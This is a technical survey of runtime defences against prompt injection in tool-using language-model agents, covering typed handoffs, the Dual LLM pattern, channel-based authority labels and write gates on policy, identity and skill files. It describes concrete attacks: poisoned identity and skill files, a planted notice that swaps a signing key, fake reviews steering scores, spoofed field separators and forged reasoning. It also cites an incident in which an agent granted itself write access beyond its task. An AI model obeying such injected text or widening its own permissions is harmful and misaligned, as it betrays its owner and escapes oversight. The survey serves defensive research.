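# Typed Channels and Separated Write Paths against Prompt Injection in Tool-Using Language-Model Agents

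## Prompt injection and the stores that decide what an agent may do

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model later reads and follows as if it were an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. It became more serious once developers connected models to tools, which are functions that send mail, query databases, run commands or edit files. A model that uses such tools to work through a task step by step is called an agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

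Some developers try to train the model to ignore hostile text, or add a classifier to catch it. Others assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and put their controls in the runtime, the ordinary software that passes data to the model and carries out its tool calls. These controls limit the form outside data can take, label it by the route it arrived on, and block certain writes to the files that hold the agent's rules, identity and abilities.

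### The agent loop

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes the loop for agents that write code. The model reads its context window, which is the text it can take in at once and holds the conversation so far. It then emits a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The runtime executes the call and appends the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the task is done. The model produces only text, and the runtime turns some of that text into effects such as file changes, so the runtime is the natural place for a check.

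For example, an assistant might triage issues in a public code repository, where strangers can file bug reports and requests. It reads each new issue, picks a category and a priority, and assigns a developer. Because the maintainers also ask it for small fixes, it can edit files in the repository and change its own settings. When a maintainer asks it to sort the new issues, the model calls a tool to fetch an issue, and the runtime appends the issue's text to the context, a few lines below the maintainer's request.

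Both now sit in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The runtime can put markers around the issue, which helps somewhat, but the markers are tokens too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and others in which current models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

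### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query them. Careless web developers used to build a query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of it, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could make the database run it. Parameterised queries solved this. The program sends the query with a gap for the input, and the database parses the query and fixes its structure before filling the gap, so it cannot treat anything in the input as a command.

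This works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can separate code from data. English has no grammar that would let a parser do this. An instruction in an issue to close the duplicates might be a request to the maintainers, a quotation from another thread, or an attempt to steer the assistant, and its form does not show which. Models also learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

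Narisetty and colleagues argue that structural defenses succeeded against SQL injection where detection failed, and conclude that for language models this structure must sit outside the model. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix, which may never exist. Both still recommend fixed limits, enforced outside the model, on what the system can do. They differ on the risk that remains with those limits in place. David C considers it permanent and advises that a system unable to tolerate it may be a poor use for a language model.

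### Indirect injection and what it can cost

A direct injection places hostile text in the user's own turn, while an indirect one places it in content the agent reads while working, so the attacker needs no access to the system. For example, a job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's software will pass it to a model. Bouras and colleagues list places where a coding agent may read injected text: project documentation, instruction files that the runtime loads automatically, skill files, comments in source code and the output of commands. A triage assistant is also exposed through the issue tracker, because its job is to read what strangers post there.

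The harm from prompt injection has three levels of severity. The mildest is a wrong answer, as when the assistant's summary makes a serious security report sound trivial. People may act on the bad summary, but a check on tool calls will not catch it because no tool call was wrong. Narisetty and colleagues list such text-only harms among the problems that this kind of defence does not address.

An injection can also cause a single wrong action. Bouras and colleagues describe a planted test file that prints an official-looking notice about a rotated signing key. An agent that follows the notice replaces the key in the source code with one the attacker holds, and once someone commits that change, the attacker can forge login tokens. The damage may be severe, but it comes from one identifiable action that someone can often reverse if they notice it in time.

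A lasting gain of privilege is worse, because the injected text changes what the agent may do from then on. To achieve this, the attacker targets the records that the runtime checks or loads into the context every time the agent starts.

### The three protected stores

The *policy store* holds rules and approval settings. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) tests a check that guards six such settings, including the directories the agent may write to, the people who may send it messages, and the commands it may not run. The check's refusal message describes an incident, with no mention of an attacker, in which an agent asked only to create a file gave itself write access to the whole home directory and then wrote there.

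The *identity store* holds the agent's persona, its standing instructions and its records about its owner. In OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its owner's machine, these are plain text files such as SOUL.md and USER.md. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) planted a false trusted contact in USER.md. The agent could then send private data to an address the attacker chose.

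The *capability store* holds tools, skills, permissions and scheduled jobs. An example is OpenClaw's skills folder, where a skill may include a script that runs directly on the machine without the model inspecting the code.

Changes to settings, scripts and identity files all outlast the session, but they take effect in different ways. The runtime applies settings directly, so an expanded list of writable directories governs every later call even if the model never reads it. A planted script stays on disk and takes effect when something runs it. The runtime loads identity files into the context at the start of each session, so text an attacker added appears as the agent's own standing guidance. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) observes that the agent then cannot tell an entry the user wrote from one a malicious skill inserted. Deleting the skill usually leaves the entry in place.

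*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) defines the attack as successful if something derived from the injected text survives into a later session and there influences an output, decision or action towards the attacker's aim. The stored version may be a paraphrase or summary, and the attacker need not be present when it takes effect. The agent, not the attacker, writes to the store, using its own legitimate access, so ordinary file permissions give little protection.

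Wang and colleagues measured the effect of poisoned files on a live OpenClaw installation connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts. Across 12 scenarios and four models, they poisoned a file in one session and tried to trigger a harmful action in another, counting a success only when the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The average success rate was 24.6% with nothing poisoned, 64.3% with a poisoned identity file, and 68.3% with a poisoned skill. The test software sent its prompts over Telegram, a channel OpenClaw uses to communicate with its owner, so these figures are better evidence of what a poisoned store does than of how easily a stranger's web page could poison one.

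The highest average in that study, 74.4%, came from a file outside the three stores of policy, identity and capability. Wang and colleagues sort an agent's lasting state into capability, identity and knowledge, where knowledge means remembered facts and preferences. A fabricated memory that the owner routinely approves refunds can have the same effect as a rule. A defence that guards only policy, identity and capability therefore needs a separate way to handle memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) shows that instructions and knowledge are not clearly separated in practice. It studies files that a coding agent is explicitly told to read and maintain, and that contain both.

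### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most of this literature uses the threat model that Narisetty and colleagues describe. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted source, knows how the system and its defences work, and can adapt the attack to them. The attacker does not control the language model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the runtime that enforces the rules. The threat model includes knowledge of the defences because earlier defences that looked strong against fixed lists of attacks failed once attackers had studied them.

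The model is also treated as untrusted. In *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents built on small models, the guarantee is meant to hold whatever instructions the model follows, so an attacker gains nothing just by finding a better way to persuade the model. These defences still depend on other things being right. CapLite trusts the user, the tools and their documentation. *AGENTCAP* (2026) trusts its policy engine, its gateway and its cryptographic keys, and acknowledges that no part of the design can make up for a source wrongly marked as trusted or a policy that permits too much. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the prompt, that text is wrongly marked as trusted from the start.

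Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, rank attackers by what they control. The weakest attacker, such as someone who writes a hostile issue, controls only content that reaches the model's context. Stronger attackers can write tool descriptions, run another agent, operate a compromised service, or influence the model itself. This ranking helps distinguish defences that seem similar. A runtime that trusts tool documentation, as CapLite's does, offers no guarantee against an attacker who publishes a tool with a dishonest description.

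### Four ideas from older computer security

**The confused deputy.** Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. When a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. The triage assistant is in the same position because it has the maintainers' permissions, and a stranger's text influences what it does next. Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit the damage the confusion can do.

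*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by every program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The report faulted a commercial operating system of the day on the last two requirements because it suspended its memory checks while working on a user's behalf and ran to some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. An agent that can edit its own policy store violates the first requirement, because it can change the rules it is checked against. A language model used as the monitor would struggle to meet the third.

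Biba's model, from the 1970s, gives every active program *s* and every stored object *o* an integrity level *i*. A program may read an object only if *i(s)* ≤ *i(o)*, and may modify one only if *i(o)* ≤ *i(s)*. If a program copies data from object *a* to object *b*, then *i(b)* ≤ *i(s)* ≤ *i(a)*, so data can't move from a lower level to a higher one. Applied strictly, the reading rule would forbid a trusted assistant to open a stranger's issue. A variant lets the assistant read the issue, then lowers the assistant's level to that of the lowest thing it has read. The assistant can still triage the issue but can no longer change its own settings. Its level stays low until a restart, so one untrusted issue, hostile or not, can block legitimate work for the rest of the session. Agent designers therefore add endorsement, in which someone with the authority to do so deliberately raises the level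 of a particular piece of data.

**Capabilities.** Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler one ticket for the statistics file and have each user supply another for the debugging output. A user with no ticket for the billing file could then not direct output there. Bouras and colleagues adapt the idea to coding agents. Their runtime keeps a table of permitted effects, such as writing below one directory, outside the model's context and blocks any call that no entry covers. "Capability store" can also mean a skills folder, which is not a table of tickets, although a hostile write to either would widen what the agent can do.

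### Where the defences would act on the triage assistant

Suppose a stranger files an issue written to make the assistant widen its own write permissions, and the model is deceived. Typing would act between reading and deciding. The part of the agent that reads the issue could pass on only a category from a fixed list and a priority number, so the stranger's sentences would never reach the part that can edit anything. Labelling would act as the issue enters the runtime, which would mark the text untrusted because it came through the public tracker, regardless of any claim in the text about its author. Write refusal would act last, when a check in the runtime called the write gate would refuse the change to the settings file because the request derived from untrusted text.

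Published designs contain a version of each. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) ties permission to individual fields, so approval of a file path cannot also select the tool or change the approval state. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) assigns origin from the channel, never from the content, assuming the runtime has authenticated the channel. The check in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* is cruder than the write gate imagined above because, for most of its six settings, it refuses any change the agent proposes, whether a stranger or the maintainer suggested it.

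## Typed payloads: limiting what untrusted data can say

A typed payload is a message whose fields can hold only values of declared types, such as a whole number or an item from a fixed list. The triage assistant has no internal message to restrict this way, because one model both reads strangers' issues and decides what to do about them. To use typed payloads, a developer first has to split the assistant into a part that reads and a part that acts, with a message passing between them.

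### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, because Willison assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between the two and stores any text the privileged model must not see.

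Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs commands for the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and summarize VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt, runs the quarantined model on it and stores the answer as VAR2. The privileged model then outputs a command to show VAR2 to the user. VAR1 and VAR2 are *opaque variables*: the privileged model can use their names in its commands but never reads their contents, so an instruction in the email can't make it call a tool.

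The email can still corrupt the summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents the FIDES system, gives the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that the split stops injected tool calls, but not injected content in a value that the plan uses. This matters most when the value is something like a recipient's address. In April 2025 Willison acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also checks where each piece of data may go.

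Opaque variables also rule out tasks in which untrusted data determines which tool to call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives the example of reading the top three emails, checking whether any contains a meeting request, and if so creating a calendar event. A planner that sees only variable names can't determine whether to call the calendar tool. Asking the quarantined model doesn't help if its answer comes back as another opaque variable.

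Such tasks are more common in some settings than in others. The same paper sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, and found that the next step depended on untrusted content in 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks. Nearly all of the triage assistant's work is of this kind, because the right category for an issue depends on what the issue says.

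Willison's original post already allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and pass it on. FIDES similarly allows Booleans and choices from short lists, although the version its developers evaluated left out the component that forces answers into those types. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which uses FIDES as a baseline, does pass such values to the planner.

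### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turned that exception into a general design and tested it. Their quarantined agent may send the privileged agent four types of value:

- integers;
- floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part;
- Booleans, which are true or false;
- enums, where the value must be one of a finite list of strings that the developer has already vetted.

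Typed payloads exclude free text because the privileged agent's model would read it like any other text and might follow instructions in it. A number or a true/false value cannot contain a sentence, and the developer writes every value an enum can take.

The developer decides in advance which facts the privileged agent needs and writes a schema, a list of named, typed fields. The quarantined agent reads the untrusted content and fills in the fields, and the model provider's structured-output feature makes the result conform to the schema. Jacob and colleagues call the completed fields a *handoff*. The privileged agent chooses its action from the handoff and the user's request, and it can still pass along opaque variables without reading them. The privileged agent can send any information to the quarantined agent, because the quarantined agent does not choose actions.

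A handoff can contain arrays and nested objects as long as every field inside them has a permitted type. Jacob and colleagues also limit arrays to a few elements to stop an attacker encoding text in them. When the handoff is empty, the design is the same as the standard split, so it covers every task the standard split covers.

### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built an undefended and a defended version of three agents, each of which has to act on what untrusted content says.

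**Shopping.** The agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, for an item that fits the user's request. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. In the attack, one review of the right product contains an instruction to leave the page and buy something else. In the defended system, the privileged agent never sees the reviews. A quarantined agent reads each one and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent works from the median of each score and the number of reviews.

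**Calendar.** The agent emails another person to agree on a meeting time. The researchers simulated 100 pairs of people, with a malicious recipient who answers every email by asking for the user's private calendar entries. In the defended version, the quarantined agent turns the email thread into an array of time slots, each from a predefined list. The meeting description is an opaque variable, which the privileged agent copies into the calendar without reading.

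**Bug fixing.** The agent repairs software from a bug report, on 180 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The injected text is an instruction to create an unrelated file. The handoff is more elaborate here. It contains a bug category from a list of about fifty, an estimate of the scope of the fix, and an array of suspicious code regions, each with a file number, a start line, an end line and a role from a short list. Software converts the file number into a path. A planner agent then explores a clean copy of the code and writes three repair plans in ordinary English, which is acceptable because the planner sees the bug report only through the handoff. A quarantined judge that can see the bug report itself compares the plans and returns the number of the best one.

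| Agent | Model | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, defended | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance in the first two cases, where a few numbers or time slots hold most of what the agent needs. In the third case, it reduced successful repairs by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the natural-language context in real bug reports, which a list of line numbers leaves out. Designing that schema also took considerable trial and error on a separate set of problems.

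The zero attack success rates mainly confirm that the software worked as designed, because each case study used one fixed piece of injected text. The argument that the design would stop a cleverer attacker rests on the types. In all three case studies, the attacker also wanted something the handoff has no field for, such as a new file or a copy of the calendar. None of them tested a review written to get a false score, which is the attack best suited to the defended shopping agent.

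### What two small numbers can carry

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies a standard result from information theory to typed boundaries. If *N* different outputs can get through and nothing garbles them, each message carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The shopping agent's handoff contains two integers from 0 to 10, which allow 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, so it carries at most about 6.9 bits. A 40-character command takes 320 bits at the usual 8 bits per character, so no single review can deliver it.

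Many reviews together could spell out a command. A pair of scores has 121 possible combinations, more than the 95 printable characters in the basic English set, so each pair could stand for one character. If the privileged model received 40 pairs in order, an attacker who controlled all of them could encode a 40-character command and hope that the model decoded it. A long array of plain integers would make this even easier, with one character code per entry, so the cap on array length matters. The shopping agent has a second protection if ordinary code computes the medians before the model sees any scores, because the order of the reviews is then lost.

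The same arithmetic shows a gap in the list of permitted types. Jacob and colleagues define an integer as any whole number, but a 100-digit number carries about 332 bits, enough for 41 characters. An integer field therefore restricts what untrusted data can say only if its range is limited. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and sets stricter limits. Its agent must give a minimum and maximum for every number it requests, can offer at most ten options in an enum, and can query each piece of hidden content at most five times per task.

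Even so, 6.9 bits is enough to influence a purchase. Suppose a product has five honest reviews with support scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the median is 4. If a seller adds one fake review scoring 10, the median rises to 4.5. With six such reviews it rises to 10, and the agent may well buy the product, even though every message had the right type and no instruction reached the privileged agent.

Taking the median score limits how much one fake review can change the result, as long as the quarantined model reads each review separately. If it read them all in one prompt, a single hostile review could control every score. For this reason, Nikolić and colleagues use a fresh context for each item.

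### False values of the right type

Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model, on the grounds that these don't change the agent's underlying task, and they list deception among the method's limits. That is a reasonable way to define prompt injection, but a misleading input can still lead an agent to buy the wrong thing or give access to the wrong person, which harms the user whether or not it counts as injection.

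Nikolić and colleagues tested how far such deception can go. Their system hides the untrusted parts of a web page from the agent, which then asks a quarantined model typed questions about them. They used a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could set every answer to any value of the right type. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail at its task, but two were security problems. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a repository called dotfiles. The agent goes down a list of hidden names, asking whether each one is dotfiles, gets a false yes for the attacker's repository and sends the invitation from there. In the other, the agent gives project access to an attacker whose username starts the same way as the intended person's.

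Both attacks need the attacker to guess the task beforehand and to influence the model through a very short name. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates at once and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering. This would catch both attacks because the genuine item is also on the list.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call the general problem *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. In their design, a planner that never sees the screen writes a complete program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, and a quarantined vision model answers questions as the program runs. An attacker can't add a step but can influence which branch runs and where the mouse clicks. For example, if the plan includes a step to dismiss cookie notices, an advertisement can imitate one. The vision model then returns the advertisement's coordinates, and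 the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Like the review scores, the coordinates are only integers, but in this case they determine which site the agent opens.

Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity, which fixes the possible actions and the conditions for taking them, from data-flow security, which protects the values that fill in those actions. The split provides only control-flow integrity. They tried checking the values by comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and by asking a second model, and they developed attacks against both checks.

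Attackers can also exploit the way data is structured. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) imitate the punctuation that separates fields, so that a model mistakes part of a comment's text for trusted details such as the author's name. Against leading agent defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while this attack succeeded up to 50% of the time. It could make a quarantined model wrongly return a correctly typed "true" when asked whether a maintainer had approved an issue. The runtime would do better to take the author's identity directly from the issue tracker, as label-based defences do.

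### Where schemas go wrong

Some schemas let an attacker choose a dangerous action. In FIDES, the quarantined model may pick the next task from a list such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A choice among three options carries less than 1.6 bits, but it still lets an attacker who wants to steal data select forwarding. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* ranks types by how much information they carry and suggests that a policy may let a consequential action depend on a Boolean from an untrusted source, since the Boolean carries only one bit. Whether that is safe depends on what the bit controls. For the triage assistant, the list "bug, feature or question" is harmless. If a developer adds "needs wider permissions" and the privileged agent grants them, a stranger can change the policy store with a single well-typed value.

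A Boolean can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an injected answer that is 1 exactly when some private notes are 1. The answer selects a branch, so the branch taken reveals the private value.

A more common mistake is to add a text field because it is useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample schema for customer emails that restricts intent and urgency to short lists but also includes a one-sentence summary and a free-text product name. This works for getting tidy output, but it fails as a security boundary because the summary can contain an instruction and still be valid. The email may even persuade the quarantined agent to write the instruction itself. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a safer email example, in which the program maps the quarantined model's reply onto a small set of categories before treating it as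 trusted.

But some tasks require the untrusted text itself. On GitLab, Nikolić and colleagues' agent could not answer questions such as what new feature an issue requests. Among 41 task templates, models gave up on four, all of which needed names, email addresses or the contents of files. When the researchers let the quarantined model return text with the user's prior approval, the agent matched the undefended version's utility. This moves the security decision to the user. In 2023, Willison had objected to frequent approval requests, predicting that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Four templates in 41 may be few enough to avoid that, but an assistant used mainly to read bug reports would need approval much more often.

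### Checking the agent's programs as well as its messages

A typed handoff restricts the privileged agent's input, but only the agent's tools limit its actions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies types to the actions too. Its agent acts by writing short programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type records what effects it may have, such as reading a file or using the network. The developer specifies the type the program must have. Before any of the program runs, a type-checker rejects it if it doesn't match and returns the error to the model for another try.

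If the developer asks for an integer, for example, the agent can compute freely but cannot delete a file, because a program that touches files has a different type. Types can also record where data came from. In one case study, the agent compiles a bibliography, and the only function that writes to the file accepts only records of a type called "Trusted". The agent cannot create these records itself and must fetch them from DBLP, a computer science database. Over 100 tasks, this agent invented none of its 925 citations, while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

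Zhou and colleagues treat the Dual LLM pattern as a special case. A main agent can start an isolated sub-agent, let it read untrusted data, and receive the result in a sealed form. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent keeps its tools. A library tracks what the sub-agent has read and blocks any calls that are no longer permitted as a result. This part of the enforcement happens at runtime, so type-checking alone does not provide it.

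The added freedom helped Zhou and colleagues' system complete more tasks. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, with policies on and no attack, it completed 8 to 10, depending on the model. CaMeL, which writes its whole program before reading any data, completed 4 to 6. Zhou and colleagues' system took about three times as long to run, mostly because it calls the model again as data comes in. Retries were rare, at 0.13 per run.

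Every model resisted all of the benchmark's own attacks even with policies off, so those attacks could not distinguish the systems. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a total failure of the model by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with injected text whenever it encountered any. With policies, the system resisted all 735 attacks, compared with 425 to 621 without them, depending on the model. But it completed only 294 to 351 of the user's tasks with policies, compared with 494 to 558 without them.

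Types guarantee only the properties they express. The bibliography agent's types ensure that each entry came from DBLP, but not that it is the paper the user wanted. An agent that must return an integer from 0 to 10 for a product review can still return 10 for a product that nobody liked.

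## Labels set by the channel on which data arrives

Types limit the form of data, and authority labels record where it came from. The runtime attaches a label when the data arrives, and the label limits what the data may cause. An attacker who writes an issue controls its text but not the route by which it reaches the agent, so nothing in the text can change the label.

A simpler design would write the label into the prompt and rely on the model to treat the data accordingly. Chat models already receive such labels.

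### What models make of role tags

The runtime wraps each stretch of a model's input in role tags that mark it as a system instruction, a user's message, the model's own reasoning, its answer or the output of a tool. Developers train models to obey the user and to treat tool output as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether models keep track of these tags.

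The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations might learn style instead of tags, because text with a user tag also sounds like a user. To prevent this, the researchers wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in all five tags in turn, so that only the tags differed between versions. For each token, the trained probe gives the probability that the model represents it as belonging to a given role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness".

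They then applied the probes to text whose style and tags conflict. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when user tags surrounded the whole conversation. The probe had learned only to detect tags, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents the two in much the same way. They also put real users' messages inside tool tags, which is how an injected command reaches an agent. Across four models, these messages scored between 76% and 88% for the user role and at most 20% for the tool role.

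Userness also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues hid the same command to send out a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They varied the text around the command, and some versions stated that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where Userness was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, and the wordings may have differed in other relevant ways. An intervention on a different attack gives stronger evidence of cause. Forged reasoning written in the model's own style succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 10% when the same argument was reworded in another style. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may distinguish roles better.

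A label in the prompt therefore competes with the style of the text it describes, which the attacker controls. OpenClaw, the personal assistant described earlier, puts uniquely numbered markers around outside content and adds a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, tested that warning on a reasoning model. The agent had saved a note about an attacker's email that recommended a daily health check and included a web address. The owner then asked the agent to set up the check from the email. In 19 of 20 trials, the model created a scheduled job that reported to the attacker's address.

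This was one scenario with one unnamed model, and it was a hard test for a warning because the owner did ask for the job. But it shows a limit of warnings, since the email needed only to supply an address, and no software after the model checked where the address came from.

### Source tags, propagation and the check

Maloyan and Namiot move the label into the runtime, where each piece of data gets a source tag naming the channel it came through, the principal (the person or account responsible for it) and the device. The owner lists trusted pairs of principal and device. Trusting a whole channel would be too coarse, because a messaging app carries both the owner's requests and other people's messages.

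Labels also have to follow data as the agent transforms it. If *S(x)* is the set of source tags behind *x*, then anything the agent derives from *x₁* to *xₙ* has the source set *S(x₁)* ∪ … ∪ *S(xₙ)*. A note that combines an email with the owner's comments carries both tags. Other systems rank sources by trust and keep the lowest rank. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks them from trusted constants through the user and tool output down to external content. A union preserves more information, so the system can name the untrusted source in a refusal. Under either rule, combining data can never make it more trusted, so raising a label requires a deliberate endorsement.

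The model's own output is harder to label because the runtime cannot determine which words in the context led to a tool call. Maloyan and Namiot assume that all of them did, so a tool call inherits the tags of everything that has appeared in the context since the session began. The model therefore can't remove the tags from outside text by rephrasing it.

The runtime then checks each action whose effects leave the agent's process, outlast the session or change something another party will read. It allows the action only if every source is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action. The owner gives approval through a separate device that the model cannot write to. Each approval covers the action's target and arguments and works only once.

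In the health-check case, the owner's request is trusted, but the saved note carries the email sender's tag, so the runtime does not create the job. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records that a runtime should check together at this point: who delegated authority to whom, and where the content came from. Here the owner delegated the task, but a stranger supplied the address.

Maloyan and Namiot published code for the check and a partial adapter for OpenClaw that covers five of the ten points their design requires. They have not deployed it or measured how often it stops attacks.

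### FIDES and the refused file write

FIDES, the Microsoft system whose hidden variables were described earlier, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label limits who may see the data, and can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the inputs is, and only people on every input's list may read it.

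Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of the confidentiality label that involves no attacker. Alex's inbox holds a preview of sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures. An agent that has read both emails can show its draft only to people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco on its own.

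The two labels need separate checks. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a person can permit the release of a sensitive document, but this does not raise the document's integrity. If it did, approving a request to send a stranger's file to a colleague would also let the file's contents direct the agent.

Microsoft included FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, from version 1.3.0. It is experimental and works only in Python. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an issue-triage assistant that can read issues, read and write files, and post comments. The developer labels whatever the issue reader returns as untrusted and sets `accepts_untrusted` to false on the file-writing tool. An injected request to overwrite a file then proceeds as follows:

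1. The assistant fetches an issue. The tool returns the title, body and author's name in one item, labelled untrusted and public.
2. The runtime adds the item to the context and combines the labels. The context was trusted until now and becomes untrusted.
3. The model follows the injected text and calls the file-writing tool.
4. Before the tool runs, the runtime compares the context's label with the tool's setting and refuses the call. The file stays as it was.

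By default, the model receives an error. A developer can instead have the runtime ask a person for approval, or can watch how labels spread with enforcement turned off before relying on enforcement.

The same example covers theft of secrets. The assistant may read a file of passwords, but doing so makes the context private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. The `max_allowed_confidentiality` setting that enforces this limit does not check integrity, so a stranger's issue could still influence a comment that contains no secrets, such as false advice to other users. Setting `accepts_untrusted` to false on the comment tool would prevent this, but the assistant would then need someone's approval to comment on an issue it had read.

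The example lets the main model read the issue directly. The framework's default setting, `auto_hide_untrusted`, puts the issue in a variable instead, following the Dual LLM pattern. The check on file writes stays in place as a second defence.

### One label for the context, or one for each value

In the example, one label covers the whole context, which keeps the check simple. But once the assistant has read an issue, even a harmless one, it can no longer fix a typo for a maintainer.

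*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* measured this drawback on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The baseline was an ordinary agent with a single context label. FIDES kept the context trusted for longer by storing untrusted values in variables, each with its own label.

| Share of tasks completed, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
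| Context label, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The travel tasks were an exception because most of their tools may run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not lower the baseline's score. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, its travel score rose to 68%. Some of the failures in banking were correct refusals. Several tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

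The ordinary agent let through 152 attacks without checks. None of the agents let any through with checks, once the developers had corrected AgentDojo's scoring. The corrected scoring excluded calls that the policy had blocked, messages that it permitted, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. The labels could hardly be wrong, because the developers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks target. The experiment therefore tested how well the runtime enforces labels, but not how well a developer would assign them.

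Labels on individual values allow more precise rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. PACT, a monitor built by Fan and colleagues, makes this distinction by giving each tool argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role a minimum trust level. Untrusted text may fill a content argument but cannot set a target or a command.

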